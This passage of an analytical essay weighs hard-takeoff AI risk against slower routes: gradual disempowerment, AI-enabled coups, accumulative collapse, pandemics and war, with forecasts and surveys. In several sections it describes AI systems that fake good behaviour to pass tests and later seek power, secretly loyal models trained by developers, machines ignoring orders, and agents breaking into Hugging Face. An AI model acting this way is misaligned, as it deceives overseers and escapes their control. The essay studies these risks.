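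Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They think an intelligence explosion is possible and worth urgent preparation, but don't give it a probability. They think AI's productivity gains are still too small to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Their most dramatic figure is that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

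That figure comes from the growth equation and depends heavily on the inputs. Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If researchers get in each other's way instead, so that λ is 0.5, reaching a tenfold pace with the same r takes 24 doublings and about 44 months, and r would have to stay at that level throughout.

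Insiders' support for such warnings deserves some weight because they can see evidence that others can't. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki has also called for "extreme caution" in his own post and expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily. But insiders may overestimate what their own methods will achieve.

Other observers disagree about the odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, and considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do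 next* (2026). They disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, but agreed that either estimate was high enough to require a serious plan.

Most of these forecasts come with conditions:

| Forecast | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takeover is about as likely as a coin flip | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Christiano and Wiblin |
| The risk of a takeover within a year is nearer 10% than 1% | None stated | Patel's interview with Christiano |
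| The risk of a takeover within a year is significantly above 10% | Developers take no precautions that would significantly slow them down | Patel's interview with Christiano |
| Superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year | Development doesn't slow down | Patel's interview with Christiano |
| AI can do AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028 | The length of task AI can do keeps doubling about every three months | Chan and colleagues |
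| AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years | AI does all the research, r stays at past levels and no other bottleneck appears | Chan and colleagues |
| An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029: about 20% (Erdil) or over 50% (Kokotajlo) | None stated | Patel's debate |

Christiano's figures also imply an estimate for the later premises. If development doesn't slow, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and the chance of a takeover in that time at significantly more than one in ten. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must put the chance of a takeover that year at over 30% once superintelligence exists. He stresses that such numbers are personal opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events to base them on.

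### What if the AI has good goals?

A hard takeoff isn't a catastrophe if the AI does what people want. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson in 2008, when he objected to equating "dominant" with "unfriendly". A mind could be more powerful than any other and still not kill people or order them around. A fast takeoff with such an AI could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, saving people who would otherwise die waiting for them.

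This objection is correct as far as it goes, so anyone who thinks a hard takeoff is dangerous also has to explain what would go wrong. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about this, and one of their main questions was how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem pretty nice. If that niceness carries over to far more capable systems, the second premise fails, and so does the rest of the argument.

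The usual reply is that a fast takeoff makes it much harder to find out whether a system's good behaviour will carry over as it becomes more powerful. A weak system that would lose any conflict with people has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Developers could learn more by watching each slightly stronger system before building the next, but a hard takeoff leaves no time for that, so they would have to rely on how systems behaved when they were too weak to get away with behaving badly.

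Another reply is that an obedient AI can be dangerous if people misuse it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about people using AI to seize power, which doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people who need to cooperate. In a hard takeoff, a few people at one company or in one government might have far better AI than anyone who could stop them, possibly without the public knowing it existed.

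*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, society would have to deal with many challenges in that time, of which AI takeover is only one. Most of these challenges wouldn't be existential on their own. A seizure of power could be, but only if it lasted. Dictators have lost power when they died or when their soldiers changed sides. A regime whose army and civil service were AI systems could outlast its founders and avoid defections, as long as those systems kept following the founders' instructions.

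## Could AI cause an existential catastrophe without a hard takeoff?

Even if AI took twenty years instead of one to go from human ability to far beyond it, the systems could still have goals their developers never intended, and people could still lose control permanently. The slower pace would give developers time to test each model before building the next and governments time to pass laws, and no company would jump years ahead of its rivals within months.

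A catastrophe can kill billions of people without being existential. If a pandemic killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would survive, and their descendants might rebuild. A loss of control can be existential even if nobody dies, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions: people no longer influence the direction of civilisation, and they have permanently lost any realistic way of regaining it. Most slow routes to catastrophe are least convincing on the second condition.

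### Systems that pursue what they can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected an AI catastrophe to be slower than the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He described it in two parts.

The first part is about goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less use for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it gives an advantage to whoever pursues something measurable. Christiano expected this to distort institutions in ways like these:

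| Who uses the AI | What they want | What the AI pursues | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | To provide something customers value | Profit | Manipulating customers and capturing regulators |
| Investors | To change the world with their money | Wealth on paper | Advisers who persuade them that they have changed it |
| Police | Less crime | Fewer complaints and a stronger feeling of safety | Hidden failures and suppressed complaints |
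| Legislators | To solve real problems | The appearance of solving them | Convincing stories that stop people noticing the problems |

For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct, so AI has to correct them, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but AI will probably take over this work too. Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết* reports a similar worry from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL, who wrote in *Science* that the greatest danger is people's shrinking understanding of AI, not its growing power.

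In the first part of Christiano's story, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano concedes that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This part of the story is therefore stronger evidence that AI could make the world badly governed than that people could never fix it.

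The second part explains why they might not be able to:

1. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
2. A system that wants influence for its own purposes also scores well, because good performance is how it gets more influence.
3. Testing for good behaviour doesn't remove such systems, because seeming nice becomes their best strategy.
4. Companies, police forces and armies hand over more and more work to AI. Occasional failures happen, and people fix them.
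5. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, some AI systems fail and make the crisis worse, which causes others to fail. Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because they now gain more by controlling whatever comes afterwards.

Christiano calls step 5 a "correlated automation failure". Such a failure is plausible because AI systems can share faults. Suppose ten essential services run on ten different systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10^20. If all ten run on the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the chance is one in a hundred.

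Step 2 is much less certain. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few goals match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from scheming. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that many agents can misbehave together, but not that training has produced systems that seek lasting power.

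A slow takeoff should also provide warnings. If an automated company steals its customers' money, governments will probably watch the next one more closely. Christiano replies that real solutions may be expensive, and that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one before a large one. His reply is strongest if they fix only the symptoms. Finding out why the systems misbehaved could help them prevent a large failure.

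The failure in step 5 would be harder to recover from than an ordinary collapse, because survivors would share the world with capable AI systems they couldn't get rid of. A commenter on Christiano's post complains that readers tend to imagine this too gently, since by then any effective army would consist of robots and people couldn't defeat it. Christiano also describes a version without any fighting, in which machines ignore a general's order and his attempts to respond depend on other machines that may ignore him too.

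Christiano calls a fast takeoff "a key risk factor" but says he would be scared even with several years to prepare. A faster takeoff leaves less time, which makes influence-seeking systems harder to catch. It also makes the slow decline he describes in the first part less likely, because that decline requires AI to spread through society first. If the takeoff were fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to arise inside one AI lab instead.

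### A state that no longer needs workers

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route to existential catastrophe in which no AI has to seek power. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. As AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute in nearly all these roles, these institutions have less reason to serve people.

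Each step can make sense to the person who takes it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer company. A technology firm starts selling robots that make hammers far faster than people can, along with AI agents that run the business side. An owner who doesn't buy them will probably lose customers to one who does.

To see how this could affect a state, suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of income a year, of which 600 are wages, and the state taxes all income at 40%. It collects 400, including 240 from workers. A general strike would cost it nearly all of that revenue, because factories and offices produce little without staff. Now suppose AI raises total income to 5,000 while wages fall to 100. The state collects 2,000, only 40 of it from workers, so a general strike would cost it about 2% of its revenue.

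The state could now afford to pay workers five times the 360 they used to take home after tax, but they have lost one of their main ways of making it do so. If the state also automates its army, police and civil service, no soldiers or officials will be left who could refuse an order.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI to job losses and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It suggests managing much of the risk at the end of this path, by making sure people's needs are met. In the example, there is easily enough money to do this. The weakest part of the argument is whether a state that no longer needs its people would stop looking after them.

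David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks AI would cause an existential catastrophe even without a hard takeoff. In an interview with Wiblin, he called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. However, states' laws, habits and voters might outlast that need.

Oil states offer some evidence, because oil revenue lets a government fund itself without relying on its citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, compares future AI revenue with oil revenue. The paper claims that most people in oil states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. This is wrong for those two countries, which spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. The comparison therefore works better for political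 power than for living standards. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its workers, and every oil state still needs soldiers and police, so a fully automated state would have even less reason to listen to its people.

*Position* recommends introducing the token tax before governments lose their incentive to do so. This timing makes sense because citizens can bargain best while the state still needs them. But the tax would replace only the lost revenue. It would also make the state's income depend on AI, much as royalties make an oil state's income depend on oil.

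Culture could change for a similar reason. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical review of the paper, praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A culture whose members stopped working would have died out. If AI did the work, that limit would disappear, and ideas that harm people could spread much further.

This slow route may depend more on hardware growth than a hard takeoff does. If each of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents ran one AI worker around the clock, they would do the work of about 63 million full-time employees, less than 2% of a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. A few hundred thousand AI researchers might be enough for a hard takeoff, but they couldn't replace the rest of the workforce. Without new chips, matching the whole workforce would take nearly four years even if software became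 three times as efficient each year, and physical jobs would also require billions of robots.

### Would aligned AI, ownership or voting keep people in charge?

A comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that power will end up with a few people, or with AI systems that have the wrong goals, instead of everyone losing it. If people's AI advisers are honest and competent, they will warn anyone who is about to lose power, such as a shareholder, board member or official. That person would have a strong interest in staying in control and could go to court or change the rules.

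Defenders of the paper reply that companies and governments, not individuals, will develop and deploy most AI. A system that faithfully serves a company serves people only as well as the company does. Duvenaud adds that even a personal AI perfectly aligned with its user can't stop competition from becoming a race to the bottom. Such an AI could truthfully tell every hammer maker that the business has to automate to survive.

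This explains how most people could lose their influence, but not how the last few people with influence would lose theirs. An owner whose AI obeys can still give it different orders, even if that costs money. Gradual disempowerment with obedient AI is therefore more likely to lead to rule by a small group than to rule by nobody.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by thezvi, argues that even a billionaire taking over the Earth and killing almost everyone who disagreed with him technically wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential would still be fulfilled. Few people would accept a definition with that result. If one person's wishes permanently decide everything, humanity has lost control of its future. The post itself is much more pessimistic. In it, thezvi treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers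 succeed in making AI obedient, and thinks people probably wouldn't survive it for long.

Owning shares is a second possible safeguard, because anyone with money in a broad index fund would get richer as the AI economy grew. But many people own no shares, the fastest-growing companies may not be open to ordinary investors, and an economy changing so radically is hard to index.

People could also be rich without having influence. Suppose people and AI-run companies each account for half of all spending. If people's spending grows by 5% a year while the AI-run companies' spending doubles every year, after ten years people will be spending 63% more than before, but their share of the total will have fallen to 0.16%. Businesses would have little commercial reason to care what people want. Owners also rely on courts and police to protect their property, so it is secure only while the state is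 willing to protect it.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots becoming legal persons in 2030 and eventually outnumbering people as voters. People would have to allow this, so it is an unlikely way for them to lose power. Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes subtler ways in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled how AI could erode human agency by replacing people in decisions, by joining the groups that decide, or by choosing which options people see. He considers the last of these the most subtle, because voters would never learn about the options AI left out.

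Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A falling override rate could mean the recommendations are getting better, but people also follow bad advice. According to РБК-Україна's *Без "повстання машин"*, 27 radiologists in an experiment made the right diagnosis about 80% of the time when an AI suggested it, but did far worse when researchers deliberately gave them a wrong suggestion.

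People could also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, so disempowerment in one of them wouldn't necessarily be global.

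Resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. But as Jedlička acknowledges, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Protesters also have the most power while employers and armies still need people. Once they no longer do, reversing the change may be impossible, as Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021). People would have no other way to run the world, the AI systems would be strong enough to stop them, and nearly all those running things, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose going back.

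Gradual disempowerment could happen without a hard takeoff, and a sudden AI takeover would make it irrelevant. But if people were still nominally in charge after a hard takeoff, it would probably happen faster. Citizens might have only a few years, instead of perhaps decades, to secure their rights while the state still needed them.

### A society too fragile to recover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent AI suddenly causes extinction or irreversible collapse. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock that it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh's view conflicts with the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive event.

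Harms could add up if shocks come faster than society can repair the damage. Suppose each shock does damage that takes four years to repair. If shocks come every ten years, society recovers fully each time. If AI makes them come every three years, each leaves a year of repairs unfinished when the next arrives. AI could also slow repairs, for example by making people trust each other less.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Propaganda and faked recordings have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and household devices give criminals a way into computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, people riot, and governments struggle to organise a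 joint response because each faces a crisis at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of this requires superhuman AI, and most of the early steps are more extreme versions of problems that already exist. The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its potential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

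Her reply shows that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent. Economies recovered from COVID-19 even though it disrupted nearly every country. Survivors of a much worse disruption would still have books, tools, farmland and useful skills. The scenario is more convincing as an existential risk if something keeps them from rebuilding, such as the influence-seeking systems that survive Christiano's correlated failure.

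Jedlička also objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies often respond to damage by making themselves more resilient. After the bank runs of the early 1930s, for example, the United States introduced deposit insurance, which removed much of the reason for later runs. In the simple example above, a government that cut the repair time from four years to two would stop the damage from accumulating. But such reforms take time and require some agreement about what is wrong, and the harms Kasirzadeh describes would make agreement harder.

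A hard takeoff makes an accumulative catastrophe less likely, because the harms would have less time to build up before something more dramatic happened. Any harms that had already built up could still matter, because a government would struggle to respond to a sudden emergency if nobody believed what it said.

### A slow seizure of power

People could also use AI to take power deliberately. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They worry about AI workers that are loyal only to an institution's leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

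*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms such a coup could take. Plotters could take over an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

An elected leader could use AI to seize power without a hard takeoff. Over twenty years, a government could buy AI systems for its tax offices, then its police, then its army, and each purchase might be legal and save money. If all the systems put the leader's instructions ahead of the law, the leader could eventually ignore an election result without anyone being able to stop him. Secret loyalties can also spread slowly. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, use it to help train later models with the same loyalty, and wait until the government depended on them.

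This would be an existential catastrophe only if it were also worldwide and permanent. A dictatorship in one country leaves the rest of the world free, unless that country can dominate the others or they all become dictatorships too. AI soldiers and officials could help a regime outlast its founders, and might also preserve the founders' values. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this "value lock-in" and gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral faults many people at the time wouldn't have recognised.

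Competition is the main obstacle to global rule in a slow takeoff. If several countries and companies have similar AI, they can defend themselves and each other. A hard takeoff would weaken this protection by turning a short lead into a large one, which makes a global seizure of power considerably more likely. Wiblin's interview lists the speed of AI progress and the automation of AI research among the risk factors. A national seizure of power, however, could happen at almost any pace.

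A plotter would also have to trust the AI. According to one comment on *AI-enabled coups*, anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with the wrong goals to take power, because the plotter couldn't easily use people to control them. A human coup could then turn into an AI takeover. If the systems handed power back to the plotter, that would at least be good evidence that they did what they were told.

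Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical government systems from several independent suppliers. They also want AI projects to share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access. But if a system can help design weapons, each additional user adds to the risk of misuse. Giving access to courts, legislatures and trusted inspectors would add much less risk than giving it to everyone.

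### Engineered pandemics and war

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier and more infectious pathogens. As an early warning, she cites 2022 research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on using machine learning to design compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. The research suggested that AI, combined with expertise in chemistry or toxicology, could make such weapons much easier to design. But someone would still have to produce them, and nerve agents don't spread from person to person.

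An engineered disease can spread, so a small group could cause a global catastrophe, but causing extinction would be far harder. The disease would have to reach islands, submarines and remote villages, and kill nearly everyone there before people could isolate themselves or develop a treatment. An attacker with advanced AI might release several diseases at once or design one that spreads for months before causing symptoms. Even then, a few thousand survivors could continue the species, though they might never rebuild an industrial society.

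A slow takeoff lowers this risk in some ways and raises it in others. It gives governments time to monitor for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and restrict access to dangerous models, but it also lengthens the period in which people can misuse AI before defences are good enough. If the chance of an engineered pandemic were 0.5% a year during that period, it would add up to almost 10% over twenty years. A hard takeoff would shorten the period but could make each month of it much more dangerous.

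A hard takeoff makes war more likely, because a country might attack before its rival gains an unbeatable lead. But at any speed of progress, AI could also cause a war by mistake if commanders act on false information it produces. РБК-Україна repeats a *Daily Mail* story that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese civilian ship because a chatbot had produced a fake report about nuclear parts on board. They reportedly stopped after one person questioned the report. This third-hand story is weak evidence, but it illustrates the danger of removing human review to save time.

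A nuclear war could kill billions of people, both directly and by ruining harvests, but some would probably survive, as in a pandemic. An AI-driven war could also become existential if the AI armies outlasted the governments that built them and no longer took orders from anyone. People could then lose control of their future even if the war killed far fewer of them than a pandemic would. Christiano thought a conflict between states was one of the most likely times for an unrecoverable automation failure.

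## Which route carries more of the risk?

AI could cause an existential catastrophe with or without a hard takeoff, so anyone who calls a hard takeoff the main risk is comparing it with the alternatives. "Main" could mean that a hard takeoff is the most dangerous way for AI to develop if it happens, that it accounts for most of the total chance of a catastrophe, or that it is the problem most worth working on. One of these claims could be true without the others.

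### Danger, likelihood and share

Suppose, for illustration, that a hard takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Slower development has the remaining 70% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The hard takeoff then contributes 9 percentage points of risk (0.3 × 0.3) and slower development contributes 7 (0.7 × 0.1), so in this example the hard takeoff is both more dangerous if it happens and the larger share of the total risk.

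If the chance of a hard takeoff drops to 20% and nothing else changes, a hard takeoff contributes 6 percentage points of risk and slower development contributes 8. Most of the risk then comes from slower development, even though a hard takeoff would still be three times as dangerous if it happened.

If a hard takeoff is k times as dangerous as slower development, it carries more of the risk whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 25% when k is 3. The table shows the hard takeoff's share of the total risk.

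| Chance of a hard takeoff | Equally dangerous (k = 1) | 3 times as dangerous | 9 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

These shares don't depend on how dangerous AI is overall, so someone who puts the total risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could agree on every number in the table.

Each route's share of the risk depends heavily on how likely a hard takeoff is, and forecasters disagree most openly about that. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives 50% or more. If those were also their chances of a hard takeoff, and both thought a hard takeoff three times as dangerous as the alternative, Erdil would attribute 43% of the risk to it and Kokotajlo at least 75%. They would then disagree about which route carries more of the risk, even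 though they agreed on how dangerous each one is.

Which problem is most worth working on depends on how much the work would reduce each danger. In the first version of the example, cutting the danger of a hard takeoff from 30% to 29% lowers the total risk by 0.3 percentage points, while cutting the danger of slower development from 10% to 9% lowers it by 0.7 points, because slower development is more likely. But if the same effort could remove a tenth of either danger, work on the hard takeoff would lower the total risk more, by 0.9 points rather than 0.7.

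The two routes also call for different work. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and more about being able to steer governments and companies. Preparations for a hard takeoff have an earlier deadline, because nobody could start them once it was under way. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff carries only a third of the risk might therefore reasonably work on it first. Some work helps in both cases, such as finding a reliable way to tell whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended.

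### What researchers say when asked

The most direct comparison of routes is an old online survey from August 2020, which 75 of 135 AI safety and governance researchers answered (56%). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the chance that each of several scenarios was the one that had happened.

One scenario was close to the classic hard takeoff, with a single hostile AI system quickly becoming able to dominate the world. The other four were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and the two slow failures that Christiano described in 2019. The median estimate for each of these five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

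Respondents varied widely around these medians. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. A quarter of respondents gave the hostile-AI scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant a random answer, the median respondent rated their confidence at 2.

So even specialists in 2020 did not agree that a sudden takeover by one AI system was the main route. Since their first year in the field, 69% of them had lowered their estimate for that scenario, though perhaps only because they had learned about other scenarios. But the scenario is narrower than a hard takeoff. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in six months and several countries then used the results to destroy each other, a respondent would have counted this as war. The answers therefore don't measure how much of the risk involves a hard takeoff, and they predate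 ChatGPT by more than two years.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run a much larger series of surveys since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest one, which was carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

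On average, respondents gave an 18.3% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. This question covers slow and fast routes together.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which received 2,778 responses. A different question in this edition covered the intelligence explosion, and AI Impacts gave each participant one of three versions. In one version, participants read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. They then estimated how likely this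 argument was to be about right.

Combining the answers to the two questions doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each route. Suppose a researcher gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance and an extinction-level outcome a 10% chance. All of that 10% could come from worlds with an explosion, or none of it could. To work out the shares, we would also need the chance of catastrophe with an explosion and without one. The five years in the explosion question is also much longer than a hard takeoff would take, and faster technological progress isn't the same as AI going far beyond human ability.

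Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. In the latest edition, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such effects and adds that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The AI Impacts sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The latest responses date from 2024, so they can't reflect the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

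Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

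The sample makes the figure of 20 out of 25 less decisive. The team invited 182 people. It found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so many had probably thought about the subject already. Participants at AI companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research. They may know more, or people who believe in such a path may be more likely to join those companies.

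In a newer survey of a broader group, by contrast, most respondents thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers for the survey in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Even if the sample were random, the 30% would have a margin of error of about nine points.

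Surveys about "catastrophe" can be even less relevant to the question. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers added more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused losses of that size in 2005, so most events that met this definition would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

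### Would a slower pace make much difference?

The economist Noah Smith agrees that an intelligence explosion would be a very big deal, but he doubts that people should be arguing about one. In November 2026, he argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that slowing AI down would only postpone an explosion, and that an explosion might be no more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way.

Smith assumes that if an explosion is possible, it starts at some level of ability, which AI will reach sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could organise one. He quotes Vinge's 1993 argument that automation brings such a large competitive advantage that banning it only ensures somebody else gets it first.

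Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would have to use that time to make progress on alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend. He and Smith therefore expect a slowdown to provide a similar amount of time, but they disagree about what people could do with it.

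Suppose an explosion would have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe if it began today. If each extra year of safety work cut the remaining risk by a fifth, a two-year delay would lower the chance to about 19%, and a five-year delay to about 10%. If each year cut the risk by only a fiftieth, two years would lower it to about 29%, and Smith would be right that the delay hardly matters.

Amodei thinks a year of safety work is worth much more now than it was in 2023, when many prominent people called for a six-month pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he proposes using the extra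 time to run the companies' systems more carefully, work on alignment, understand what happens inside models, and develop better tests.

Smith replies that once progress becomes explosive, human alignment research will immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI will determine its own alignment. This is a good objection to any plan that leaves most of the alignment work until the explosion. It is weaker against work done beforehand, because the goals of the first self-improving system could affect all its successors. If keeping those successors safe were really one of its goals, we could worry much less about it doing most of the later research.

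One can also agree with Smith that two years is too short and conclude that people should ask for more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He notes that the American lead over China is much shorter, so a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

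Smith also questions whether an explosion would be more dangerous than the slow route. He points out that in about three years AI went from struggling to add numbers to solving problems too hard for any human mathematician, and nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. At the current pace, he argues, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without an explosion.

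Speed is one reason to think a hard takeoff is more dangerous, because it leaves developers far fewer chances to test one generation of AI before building the next. If Smith is right that the two routes are equally dangerous, the explanation could be that slower development is more dangerous than people think, rather than that a hard takeoff is safer. In the first example, raising the danger of slower development from 10% to 30% would raise its contribution from 7 points to 21, while the hard takeoff would still contribute 9. Smith's argument would then be a reason to slow down even if a hard takeoff never happened.

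He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth changes in the economy. When a technology becomes useful enough for a particular job, businesses adopt it quickly and the gains come in a burst, as happened with electricity and computer-controlled machines. People in each industry might therefore get little warning, even if AI took twenty years to go from human ability to far beyond it.

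### Warnings and responses in 2026

A slower takeoff is supposed to be safer partly because people can react to small failures before a large one. The events of 2026 partly test this, since AI was improving unusually fast but a hard takeoff hadn't happened yet.

The most prominent warning came in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

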